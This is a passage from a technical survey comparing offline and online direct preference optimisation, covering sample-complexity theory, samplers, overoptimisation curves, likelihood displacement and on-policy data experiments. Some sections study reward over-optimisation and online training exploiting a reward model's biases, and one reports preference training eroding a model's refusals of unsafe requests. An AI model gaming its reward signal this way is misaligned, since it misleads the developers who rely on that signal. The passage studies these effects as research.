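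They prove that the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in both settings, up to logarithms, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' separation, because on-policy DPO also needs a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ when $\epsilon$ is very small, since the labels are noisy. The separation concerns whether poor initial coverage multiplies that number.

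Kim and colleagues propose another way to handle poor coverage, using a fixed sampler instead of an exploration bonus. Half of the pairs come from the current policy, and the other half come from a distribution that the developer computes before training. The developer computes it using G-optimal design, a method from experimental statistics that chooses measurements to minimise the largest uncertainty in any prediction. The developer first finds a distribution over responses for each prompt, then works out how often to use each prompt.

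Two rounds are then enough, with about $dR^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons in each. With ten features and the same radius and error as before, that is 25,000 per round, whether the starting model's coverage coefficient is 1,000 or a billion. The error here gives less weight to features in which the target policy's responses hardly vary. The method works because the weights of ten features determine the score of every response, including good ones that nobody has sampled. However, the design requires a calculation over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model without further approximations.

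### How many gradient steps each sampler needs

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, count gradient steps instead of comparisons. They assume that each response has its own parameter, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that every step uses the exact average gradient over all pairs. The error is the largest remaining difference between a true score gap and the gap that the policy implies. After $T$ steps it is at most

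$$\text{uniform sampling: } 0.588^{T}, \qquad\qquad \text{mixed sampling: } 0.611^{\,2^T-1}.$$

Uniform sampling converges linearly, so each step removes a fixed share of the remaining error. Mixed sampling converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. Uniform sampling needs 27 steps to guarantee an error below one millionth, and mixed sampling needs 5. A lower bound for an example with three responses confirms that uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly.

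The difference comes from the shape of the sigmoid. DPO's gradient depends on errors in preference probabilities, and the sigmoid turns an error in a score gap into a smaller error in probability when the gap is large. Training therefore corrects pairs with large gaps more slowly, and no single learning rate suits every pair. Sampling each pair in proportion to the inverse of the sigmoid's slope cancels the effect. For a score gap $z$, this inverse is

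$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}.$$

The constant 2 corresponds to uniform sampling. The exponentials correspond to pairs in which one response comes from a distribution that favours high scores and the other from one that favours low scores. With this mixture and the right learning rate, the first-order error disappears, leaving only a quadratic error. The true scores are unknown, so the practical version uses the policy's implicit rewards.

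Nobody can sample uniformly from all strings, so Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with one that favours likely responses. In on-policy DPO and the original form of offline DPO, the two responses in a pair come from the same distribution, and neither method corrects for the sigmoid's slope. Shi and colleagues therefore put both methods in the same class as uniform sampling. This classification is an interpretation, since the theorems cover only uniform sampling and the mixed samplers.

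The classification does not imply that the two methods perform equally well. Exact gradients include every comparison at every step, so no response is missing from the data and Kim and colleagues' coverage problem does not arise. In Shi and colleagues' experiment on the Safe-RLHF dataset, after three rounds, responses to test prompts beat the reference model's 73.3 per cent of the time with offline DPO, 78.3 per cent with on-policy DPO and 80.7 per cent with their mixed sampler. The same reward model was used to label the training data and judge the results.

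The quadratic rate also depends on exact gradients. Shi and colleagues prove that when gradients are noisy, mixed sampling quickly reduces the error to a level proportional to the noise. They have no corresponding upper or lower bound for uniform sampling, so they have not proved a separation in that setting.

### Why online methods win even without new labels

The theorems about fresh labels cannot explain an online advantage when a reward model trained on the old pairs does all the labelling. Swamy and colleagues tested this situation with Pythia models on a summarisation task. The reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons. Offline and online DPO used the same DPO loss and settings. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest.

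Swamy and colleagues report that online DPO outperformed offline DPO, although the two methods should have tied. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with ones written by people. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO had a win rate of 49.7 per cent, which rose to 52.2 per cent after a second pass over the data. Online DPO from the same starting model reached 56.1 per cent with the same number of gradient steps as a single offline pass.

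Their explanation is that judging a summary is often easier than writing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. If a simple function can score summaries, a network can learn it from relatively few comparisons. The second stage then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels but aren't optimal for any simple reward function.

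Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model comes from a restricted set of simple functions, and the policy class contains the best policy for each function, the two-stage method gives the same result as DPO restricted to those best policies. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction on DPO without first training a reward model.

This is consistent with the exact correspondence between policies and scores in DPO's derivation, because that correspondence doesn't make the two equally easy to learn. A reward model scores a finished text. DPO builds its score from the probability of each token, and a good probability for the next token depends on everything that could follow it. Computing a policy's implicit reward takes only a logarithm, whereas finding the best policy for a reward function means solving a reinforcement learning problem.

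Several results fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as full-sized ones, which suggests that scoring is simple. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did. Nearly tripling the training set with extra prompts barely improved online DPO, which counts against the idea that more samples simply make optimisation easier.

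Swamy and colleagues also tried to remove the gap between generation and verification. They first had the models write two-word summaries, which should be nearly as easy to write as to judge. Offline DPO won 21.9 per cent of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to only 23.2 per cent. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a hidden reference summary. A reward model would have to know the hidden text to score summaries accurately, and anyone who knew that text could copy it. The average score was 0.354 after offline DPO and 0.352 after a further online round.

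Both tests are consistent with the explanation, but neither rules out others. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible two-token responses, compared with $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens. Shorter responses are therefore much easier to cover, which would also shrink the gap if coverage were the cause. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model cannot access the text that determines the correct labels, so its judgements of new responses may be too poor to help for that reason alone. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this hypothesis among the six they considered.

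### Which assumption produces which difference

The table shows what each result changes relative to the tie:

| Result | Who labels new responses | What changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues, theorem | Reward model fitted to the old pairs | Nothing | Offline and online tie |
| Song and colleagues | Reward model fitted to the old pairs | Bounded scores for the reward model only, with incomplete coverage | Offline needs coverage of all responses, online only of policies near the reference |
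| Kim and colleagues | Annotator with the true preferences | Fresh labels in each round | Poor coverage no longer multiplies the cost of precision |
| Xie and colleagues | Annotator with the true preferences | Fresh labels and deliberate exploration | Cost no longer depends on the starting model's coverage |
| Shi and colleagues | Exact preferences for all pairs | A limited number of gradient steps | Plain offline and on-policy DPO fall in the same class, mixed samplers are faster |
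| Swamy and colleagues, experiments | Reward model fitted to the old pairs | Limited data and imperfect training | Online wins, perhaps because scoring is easier to learn than writing |

Which of these results apply to a developer depends on who or what labels the new responses. If the labels come from a reward model fitted to the old pairs, the developer doesn't get Kim and colleagues' saving in human comparisons. Any advantage then has to come from better control of how the policy moves, or from the fact that judging responses is easier to learn than generating them. If people or an independent model label the new responses, the saving is possible as long as the starting model's samples are varied enough for the first batch to point towards better responses.

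## Training experiments on overfitting to fixed data

If the offline loss leads to bad policies in practice as well as in theory, training longer or with a smaller $\beta$ should eventually make responses worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this on models of three sizes in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

### Quality rises and then falls

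The experiments used openly released Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The data were 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. After supervised training on TL;DR, each model made one pass over the pairs with one of three losses and one of seven values of $\beta$. The losses were DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). The SLiC loss is $\max(0,\,1-\beta m)$, so a pair stops contributing to training once its margin $m$ reaches $1/\beta$. The version of IPO in these experiments also has a target margin of $1/\beta$, twice the target given earlier. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

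With all three losses, the summaries' win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference grew. The same thing happened within single runs. When $\beta$ was small, most runs did best after the first 25 per cent of the data (23,000 pairs, or about 180 updates) and then declined while the KL divergence kept growing.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the hump with a formula from earlier work on reward models:

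$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. It halved the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the data support a hump more than they support this particular formula.

With 256 posts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between individual runs mean little. The pattern is more reliable because it recurs across losses and model sizes, and again with DPO and SLiC on Google's Gemma2-2b and a dataset of dialogues. The timing of the peak is less certain because every Pythia run used the same learning rate, which reached its full value only after 150 updates, shortly before the peak. A lower rate might have moved the peak.

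Larger models and IPO both reduced the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference and began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO also ended closer to the reference than the other losses at the same $\beta$, as expected from its finite target for the margin. But SLiC performed much like DPO, even though its loss gives no reason to push the margin past $1/\beta$ either, so unbounded margins are unlikely to be the whole cause. Unlike SLiC, IPO also penalises margins that overshoot its target.

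### Decline within a single pass

Each pair appeared only once in these runs, whereas in textbook overfitting a model sees the same examples many times, and its loss on them falls while its loss on new examples rises. The model had not trained on a pair before reaching it, so each update moved it, on average, towards a lower DPO loss on the whole distribution that supplied the pairs. Memorising repeated pairs therefore cannot by itself explain a decline during such a pass. It may still contribute, since supervised training had already used TL;DR summaries and similar text may recur across pairs. But the main problem must be that a lower DPO loss on these pairs stopped corresponding to better summaries.

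The held-out measurements are consistent with this. Rafailov and colleagues checked how often each model's implicit reward ranked a pair of summaries correctly, and found that this accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The DPO loss predicted quality equally poorly. A model can therefore learn to tell which of two summaries people prefer without learning to write better ones.

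This design does not separate overfitting from flaws in the labels. People labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could come from the model learning human preferences that GPT-4 does not share. Preference datasets also often favour longer answers, a known flaw that DPO amplifies. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward for small models and for runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features. But a length penalty did not remove the hump, and may have made it worse, so length bias is not the only cause.

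Their own explanation, developed earlier in theory, is that the loss does not determine the probability of uncompared responses. To test whether training moves probability to such responses, they built a small tree with three choices at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible sequences. They trained a recurrent network to imitate three of the sequences, then trained it on one preference between two of them. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, substantial probability moved to sequences outside the pair, and the probability of the pair itself often fell. The DPO runs were noisy and did not settle on one outcome. Label noise cannot explain these results, because the single label had no other label to conflict with, but one comparison is also extremely little data.

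In an appendix, they add a second explanation, which treats the model's next-token scores as estimates of future reward. The value of a half-written response then depends on every possible continuation, including tokens that never appeared in the data. When $\beta$ is small, this value is close to the highest estimated value among the continuations, so one overestimate can dominate it. None of their experiments isolates this effect.

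### When the chosen response loses probability

DPO only trains the model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and often both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the lost probability shifts to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

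They looked for it in the simplest case they could construct. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model answers with a single token whether it agrees. After brief supervised training on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
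|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall in the table is harmless, because Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes" but moved to versions of the same word in lowercase or with a leading space. OLMo-1B had learned to prefer "No" to "Never", but it moved towards "Yes". IPO gave similar results, as did models without the initial supervised training. The experiment had no conflicting labels, long responses or interference between prompts, so displacement does not require any of them.

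The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model summarises the text so far as a vector $h$, the hidden state, and gives each token $z$ the score $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, where $W_z$ is that token's vector. A DPO update moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$. The components that the two vectors share cancel, and moving $h$ along the remaining difference may raise the score of a third token.

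Suppose "No" has the vector $(-2, 1)$, "Never" has $(-3, -1)$ and "Yes" has $(2, 1)$. Training moves $h$ in the direction $(1, 2)$, and a step of that length changes their scores by 0, $-5$ and $+4$. If their probabilities were 85, 5 and 10 per cent before the step, they are about 13, 0 and 87 per cent after it. The step raises the margin of "No" over "Never" by 5 and lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.47 at $\beta = 0.1$, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

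For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $a$ be the sum of the hidden states along the chosen response and $b$ the sum along the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\langle a, b\rangle - \|a\|^2.$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on different subsets of UltraFeedback and found that the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not.

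They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which the chosen response was a refusal. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent because training moved probability from the chosen refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the chosen responses. Neither label noise nor a shortage of data explains this displacement, since the labels expressed the intended preference and training on fewer pairs gave a safer model.

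### Pushing down what is already unlikely

Longer responses can also lose probability through what Ren and Sutherland (2024) called the squeezing effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats this as another name for likelihood displacement, but the effect does not require the two responses to be similar. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns token scores into probabilities. A step that lowers one token's log-probability also raises the score of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

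Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60, 30, 9.99 and 0.01 per cent, and training pushes down the last one. A step of size 1 raises the first three scores by about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first token's probability then rises from 60 to 68 per cent, while the second's falls from 30 to 25. The rejected token's probability could fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, so almost all of the first token's gain came from the second and third tokens.

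When the two responses are single tokens after the same prompt, these side effects cancel because DPO raises one token's probability as it lowers the other's. With longer responses, the effects stop cancelling once the responses diverge, because the rejected response's later tokens then follow text that is not in the chosen response. Shared parameters can spread the effect to other text. *MaPPO* (2025) describes the overall result as probability moving from almost every response to the one that is already most likely under the model.

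This explains why rejected responses from other models are particularly risky. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a rejected response sampled from the policy itself usually has a fairly high probability, which weakens the squeeze. For offline training, the thesis tests extending the supervised training data to make the rejected responses more probable before DPO begins. Other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO. Comparisons with ChatGPT and Claude 3 as judges also indicated that response quality improved.

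*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers poor. DPO's weighting of pairs offers little protection against them, because every pair starts with a weight of one half, however poor its rejected response. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.27 when the margin reaches 10.

However, removing the push against rejected responses may not be an improvement. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into a part that raises the probability of chosen responses and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The second part had no clear effect on behaviour close to the training data but did affect behaviour further from it, mostly late in training. This part may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised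 training, though its effect on win rates was ambiguous.

The chosen responses can also be expected to lose some probability in a successful run. If the reference policy has learned to imitate them, averaging over the chosen responses is roughly the same as averaging over the reference policy. The average change in their log-probability during training is then about $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference, including a better one. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this average change on held-out summaries and found the same hump as before. Win rates rose while the chosen responses lost probability, and fell only after they had lost more.

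### Weighting old pairs by the current policy

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, removed one of the ambiguities in the earlier study by using the same reward model to label the pairs and score the results. A decline therefore cannot come from a mismatch between the preferences used for labelling and those used for scoring. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR, and at $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of its regularised variants still peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then got worse.

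Their explanation concerns the KL penalty that DPO is supposed to contain. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately a term that rewards larger margins plus a penalty proportional to the average of $m^2$. If the responses come from the current policy, the gradient of this penalty is proportional to the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If they come from the reference policy, the two gradients agree only while the current policy stays close to the reference. In an example with four possible responses, the gradients diverged quickly as $\beta$ became small and could point in opposite directions.

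Importance sampling corrects for this without generating new responses. It multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)},$$

so that pairs the current policy would rarely produce count for little. If the reference policy generated the pairs and gives every response some probability, the weighted loss equals the online DPO loss on average. The weights vary enormously, though. If the policy makes every token of two 100-token responses 5 per cent more likely, the pair's weight is about 17,000, and if 5 per cent less likely, about 0.00003. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, but their description calls for the smaller.)

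At $\beta = 0.01$, the weighted version of DPO did not decline over two passes, and its KL divergence levelled off at about 30. The average ratio of policy to reference probabilities fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs had any effect. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping without validation data.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the weight on the only pair, A against B, would be 0.000004 under the A-heavy policy and less than a billionth under the C-heavy one. In both cases, training on the pair would have almost no effect on the policy. Weighting can therefore halt a drift towards C, but it cannot reverse the drift afterwards and provides no evidence about whether C is good.

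On the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dialogues, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one training pass, the weighted method's responses beat the dataset's chosen ones 74.0 per cent of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, against 71.1 per cent for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, the weighted method scored 6.33 per cent, above DPO's 5.81 but below the 6.85 of chi-squared regularisation. The dialogue results also depended heavily on the judge. DPO with a length penalty scored two points higher than plain DPO under a reward model, but 13 points lower under GPT-4.

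### Several passes and an ensemble

Barla and colleagues trained for several passes over UltraFeedback, so both repeated examples and drift could hurt performance. After each pass, they measured win rates against the starting model, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. With DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, win rates rose during the first few passes and then fell sharply for every model they tried, up to 34 billion parameters. Higher loss on held-out pairs was even associated with better win rates.

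Their method, PEPO, which combines models trained on separate parts of the data and favours responses they agree on, improved and then levelled off. It needed three models for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Using more made Zephyr and Mistral worse, because each model then trained on fewer pairs.

Comparing PEPO with DPO at the same number of passes favours PEPO in one respect. When PEPO uses three models, each trains on a third of the data, so it makes only as many updates in three passes as DPO makes in one. Some of PEPO's stability may come from these fewer updates. But each model also repeats a smaller set of pairs, which should make memorisation worse.

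Barla and colleagues also compared each method at its best checkpoint:

| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared regularisation | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These figures measure peak quality, before any later decline, so PEPO's advantage here can't come only from avoiding the collapse that follows too much training. All runs used a single random seed, so the reported uncertainty of about 1.5 points does not include variation between training runs.

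PEPO's falling acceptance rate gives more direct evidence of overfitting. The exact version of PEPO accepts a sampled response only when its models agree on it, and the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training continued. Evaluation took about 80 hours on one GPU, compared with little more than one hour for a faster approximation. The models started from the same weights and differed mainly in which pairs they saw, so their growing disagreement reflects the particular pairs each model saw. However, small differences per token multiply over a long response, so the acceptance rate exaggerates how differently the models behave.

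Barla and colleagues also simulated a case with good data but a poor reference. The best of three responses made up 93 per cent of the data, but the reference gave it a probability of only 0.00025. Chi-squared regularisation failed because it treated the best response as uncertain, although the data covered it well. PEPO found the best response. The failure was due to a wrong assumption about where the data came from, so better labels would not have fixed it.

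### A test with a strict output format

In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models to adjust a loudspeaker's sound on request. Given a request such as "make it warmer", a model must answer with two numbers between $-6$ and 6. Any answer in another format fails, so bad outputs are easy to count. For training, they used a map of user preferences that they built from about 90,000 listener judgements.

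They compared offline DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the share of answers in the correct format, on a type of request absent from training:

| $\beta$ | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
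| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

Stylianou and colleagues interpret DPO's failures as format collapse, in which the policy drifts to malformed answers that no pair in the dataset penalises. The smaller model's improvement with larger $\beta$ fits this account, but the larger model's results fit it less well, because its success rate falls from 69 to 10 per cent when $\beta$ increases.

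In the first row, $\beta = 0$, so the DPO loss is the constant $\log 2$ whatever the policy does. Its gradient is zero, and training should leave the model almost unchanged. If the code follows the printed formula, the 0 per cent in that row describes the untrained models with the short prompt used for training. DPO would then have failed to teach the format fully, rather than made the models forget it. With a longer prompt that included worked-out settings, the untrained models used the correct format 54 and 100 per cent of the time, but the DPO runs did not use that prompt.

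The experiment also does not show that online sampling alone explains GRPO's success. GRPO gave every malformed answer the lowest possible reward, so it trained the model directly on the format. It also used a different loss and learning rate, and ran for about six hours, compared with one hour for DPO. An online DPO run with the same preference map and the same treatment of malformed answers would isolate the effect of fresh samples.

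## Training experiments in which the model's own samples do harm

Fresh samples from the model don't always make better training data than fixed pairs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* by changing only the source of the responses and keeping the loss, prompts and annotator the same. One model improved three times as much with its own samples as with fixed pairs, but another improved less than half as much.

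### Fixed and on-policy pairs in five models

Sun and colleagues used about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The fixed pairs consisted of the dataset's own responses, which come from several other language models. For the on-policy pairs, the model under training wrote two responses to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair, replacing GPT-4's original labels on the fixed pairs.

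Each model trained for two rounds at $\beta = 0.01$, with one pass over the data per round. Each round used either fixed or on-policy data, and every model was trained in all four possible orders. The sampling model was refreshed only between rounds, after about 480 updates, so the on-policy rounds were semi-online. Each round also used the latest version of the model as its reference policy.

The measure of quality was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's. Scores are corrected for length. The table gives the change in win rate from a single round, in percentage points. The last column shows the share of comparisons in which PairRM preferred the model's own responses to the fixed ones before that round.

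| Model | Earlier round | Fixed pairs | On-policy pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | +3.14 | +9.45 | 62% |
| | Fixed | +0.10 | +12.84 | 66% |
| | On-policy | +2.32 | +10.48 | 69% |
| Zephyr-7B | None | +12.65 | +5.58 | 40% |
| | Fixed | +3.00 | +12.51 | 66% |
| | On-policy | +8.52 | +5.46 | 58% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | None | +0.16 | −1.60 | 23% |
| | Fixed | +0.47 | −1.05 | 25% |
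| | On-policy | +1.52 | +1.34 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | +1.83 | −0.56 | 35% |
| | Fixed | +2.03 | +0.41 | 47% |
| | On-policy | +2.23 | +0.90 | 38% |
| Pythia-6.9B | None | −0.53 | −0.79 | 22% |
| | Fixed | +1.23 | +0.73 | 26% |
| | On-policy | +1.77 | +1.19 | 24% |

Llama had already gone through RLHF, while the other four models had received only supervised training on dialogues. Zephyr's results are the clearest evidence against starting with on-policy data. Two on-policy rounds raised its win rate from 8.12 to 19.16 per cent, whereas a round on fixed data followed by an on-policy round raised it to 33.28 per cent.

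The evidence from the three weakest models is less conclusive. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points, so many of the differences in their win rates could be noise. These three are also the only models whose win rates fell after on-policy training, by at most 1.6 points.

### Whether two stages explain the pattern

Sun and colleagues explain these results with two stages of training. In the first, "preference injection", the model has learned too little about the annotator's preferences to generate good responses by itself, so it learns most from diverse pairs. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it already generates good responses and learns most from high-quality pairs. On this account, Llama was in the second stage throughout, and Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia were in the first. Zephyr moved from the first to the second after a round of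 training on fixed pairs.

The stages by themselves only redescribe the results, because Sun and colleagues define each one by which kind of pair works better. Their test for the stage adds a prediction that a developer can check before training. The current model writes two responses to each of 2,000 held-out prompts, and PairRM compares each of them with the two fixed responses to the same prompt. If the model's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the model counts as being in the second stage and should train on its own samples. The test costs about 3 per cent as much as a training pass. (The printed formula for the score gives the fixed responses' share of wins, but the rest of the paper treats it as the model's share.)

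In the table, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, though always choosing fixed pairs would have been right in 11. The test failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round. With the SLiC loss in place of DPO, it was right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, it picked on-policy pairs for Llama after a fixed round, and training on them cut the win rate from 28.88 to 12.66 per cent.

The test's theory uses an ideal distribution over texts, $\pi_G$, defined so that the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\log\pi_G(y_1) - \log\pi_G(y_2))$. Sun and colleagues assume, without proof, that pairs work best when they come from a distribution close to $\pi_G$. In practice, the test only checks which responses the annotator likes better. The result depends on the fixed dataset and the annotator as well as on the model. Sun and colleagues point out that the same model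 can therefore be in different stages relative to different datasets.

Sun and colleagues ran a control experiment that further supports this account. They trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labelled by PairRM. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but both responses in each pair come from a single model, as in on-policy data.

| Source of the pairs | Zephyr's gain in the first round | Gain after a fixed round |
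|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (several models) | +12.65 | +3.00 |
| Llama | +5.41 | +8.55 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.58 | +12.51 |

In the first round, Llama's responses helped Zephyr no more than Zephyr's own did, so the problem was not that Zephyr was training on its own responses. Low quality doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama response to the chosen UltraFeedback response 59 per cent of the time, after correcting for length. That simpler explanation follows from the argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can learn. According to the same paper, a larger contrast between chosen and rejected responses adds little once there is enough, but two samples from one model may not have enough contrast.

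Sun and colleagues attribute the first-round difference to diversity, which they measure as the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. But responses from several models probably also vary more in quality, which makes the labels more reliable, and they may include styles that Zephyr rarely uses. Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters before training, 1,903 after a fixed round and 1,278 after an on-policy round. The control supports the idea that a weak model needs varied pairs, but because it changes all of these properties at once, it does not show which kind of variety matters.

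### Wrong labels and missing responses

On-policy training can fail because the annotator mislabels the responses in a pair. Sampling bias is a different failure, in which a good response never appears in a pair, so even a perfect annotator cannot favour it.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, report a case that looks like annotator error. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on part of a human-labelled dataset and then used it as the annotator for the larger Qwen2.5-3B. It labelled the dataset's remaining pairs in the offline setting and new responses from the larger model in the online setting. In both settings, they gave more weight to pairs when the annotator was more confident.

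The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above that of the same model before preference training:

| Annotator and source of pairs | HH-RLHF dialogues | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Weak annotator, offline | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Weak annotator, online | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Dedicated reward model, online | 85.3% | 66.9% |

With the weak annotator, online training made the summaries worse more often than better. In the last row, online DPO with the same 3-billion-parameter model did much better with a different annotator, which also had only 0.5 billion parameters, so on-policy sampling was not the problem. Confidence weighting made little difference to the weak annotator's online results, which were 56.3 and 44.1 per cent without it.

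Afzali and colleagues conclude that the weak annotator failed because the model's new responses were unlike those the annotator had learned from. In a plot of text embeddings, the model's responses fall in a different region from the dataset's, which supports this conclusion but doesn't show that the annotator mislabelled them. Another possible explanation is that the dedicated reward model is better at judging any text. Measuring the weak annotator's accuracy on pairs from the dataset and on pairs of the model's responses would separate these explanations.

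*CroCo* (2026) describes a similar result for EuroLLM-9B on Danish tasks. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model, although the same reward model labelled the pairs for both. *CroCo*'s explanation is that online training exploits the reward model's biases. The flat score is consistent with this, but also with the model having learned very little.

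Annotator error may also have affected Zephyr's first round. Sun and colleagues used PairRM to annotate every pair, but it can be less accurate when two responses from one model are nearly alike.

### Whether pairs become too similar

Few experiments directly measure the quality gap within on-policy pairs. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead measured how similar the two responses in each pair were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Pairs written by Mistral-7B-Instruct had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for UltraFeedback pairs. The model also gave its own chosen and rejected responses almost the same log-probability on average, at −107.8 and −110.4. For UltraFeedback, the averages were −361.5 and −461.1.

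The self-generated pairs, though similar, still produced the better model. With PairRM labelling both kinds of pair, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 23.7 per cent after training on self-generated pairs and 20.8 per cent with UltraFeedback. One difference from Zephyr's first round is that Shen and colleagues paired the best and worst of several samples, which widens the gap between them, while Sun and colleagues drew only two.

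*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses in self-rewarding training. In this method, a model writes several responses, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap shrank to a ninth of its original size, as scored by an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini.

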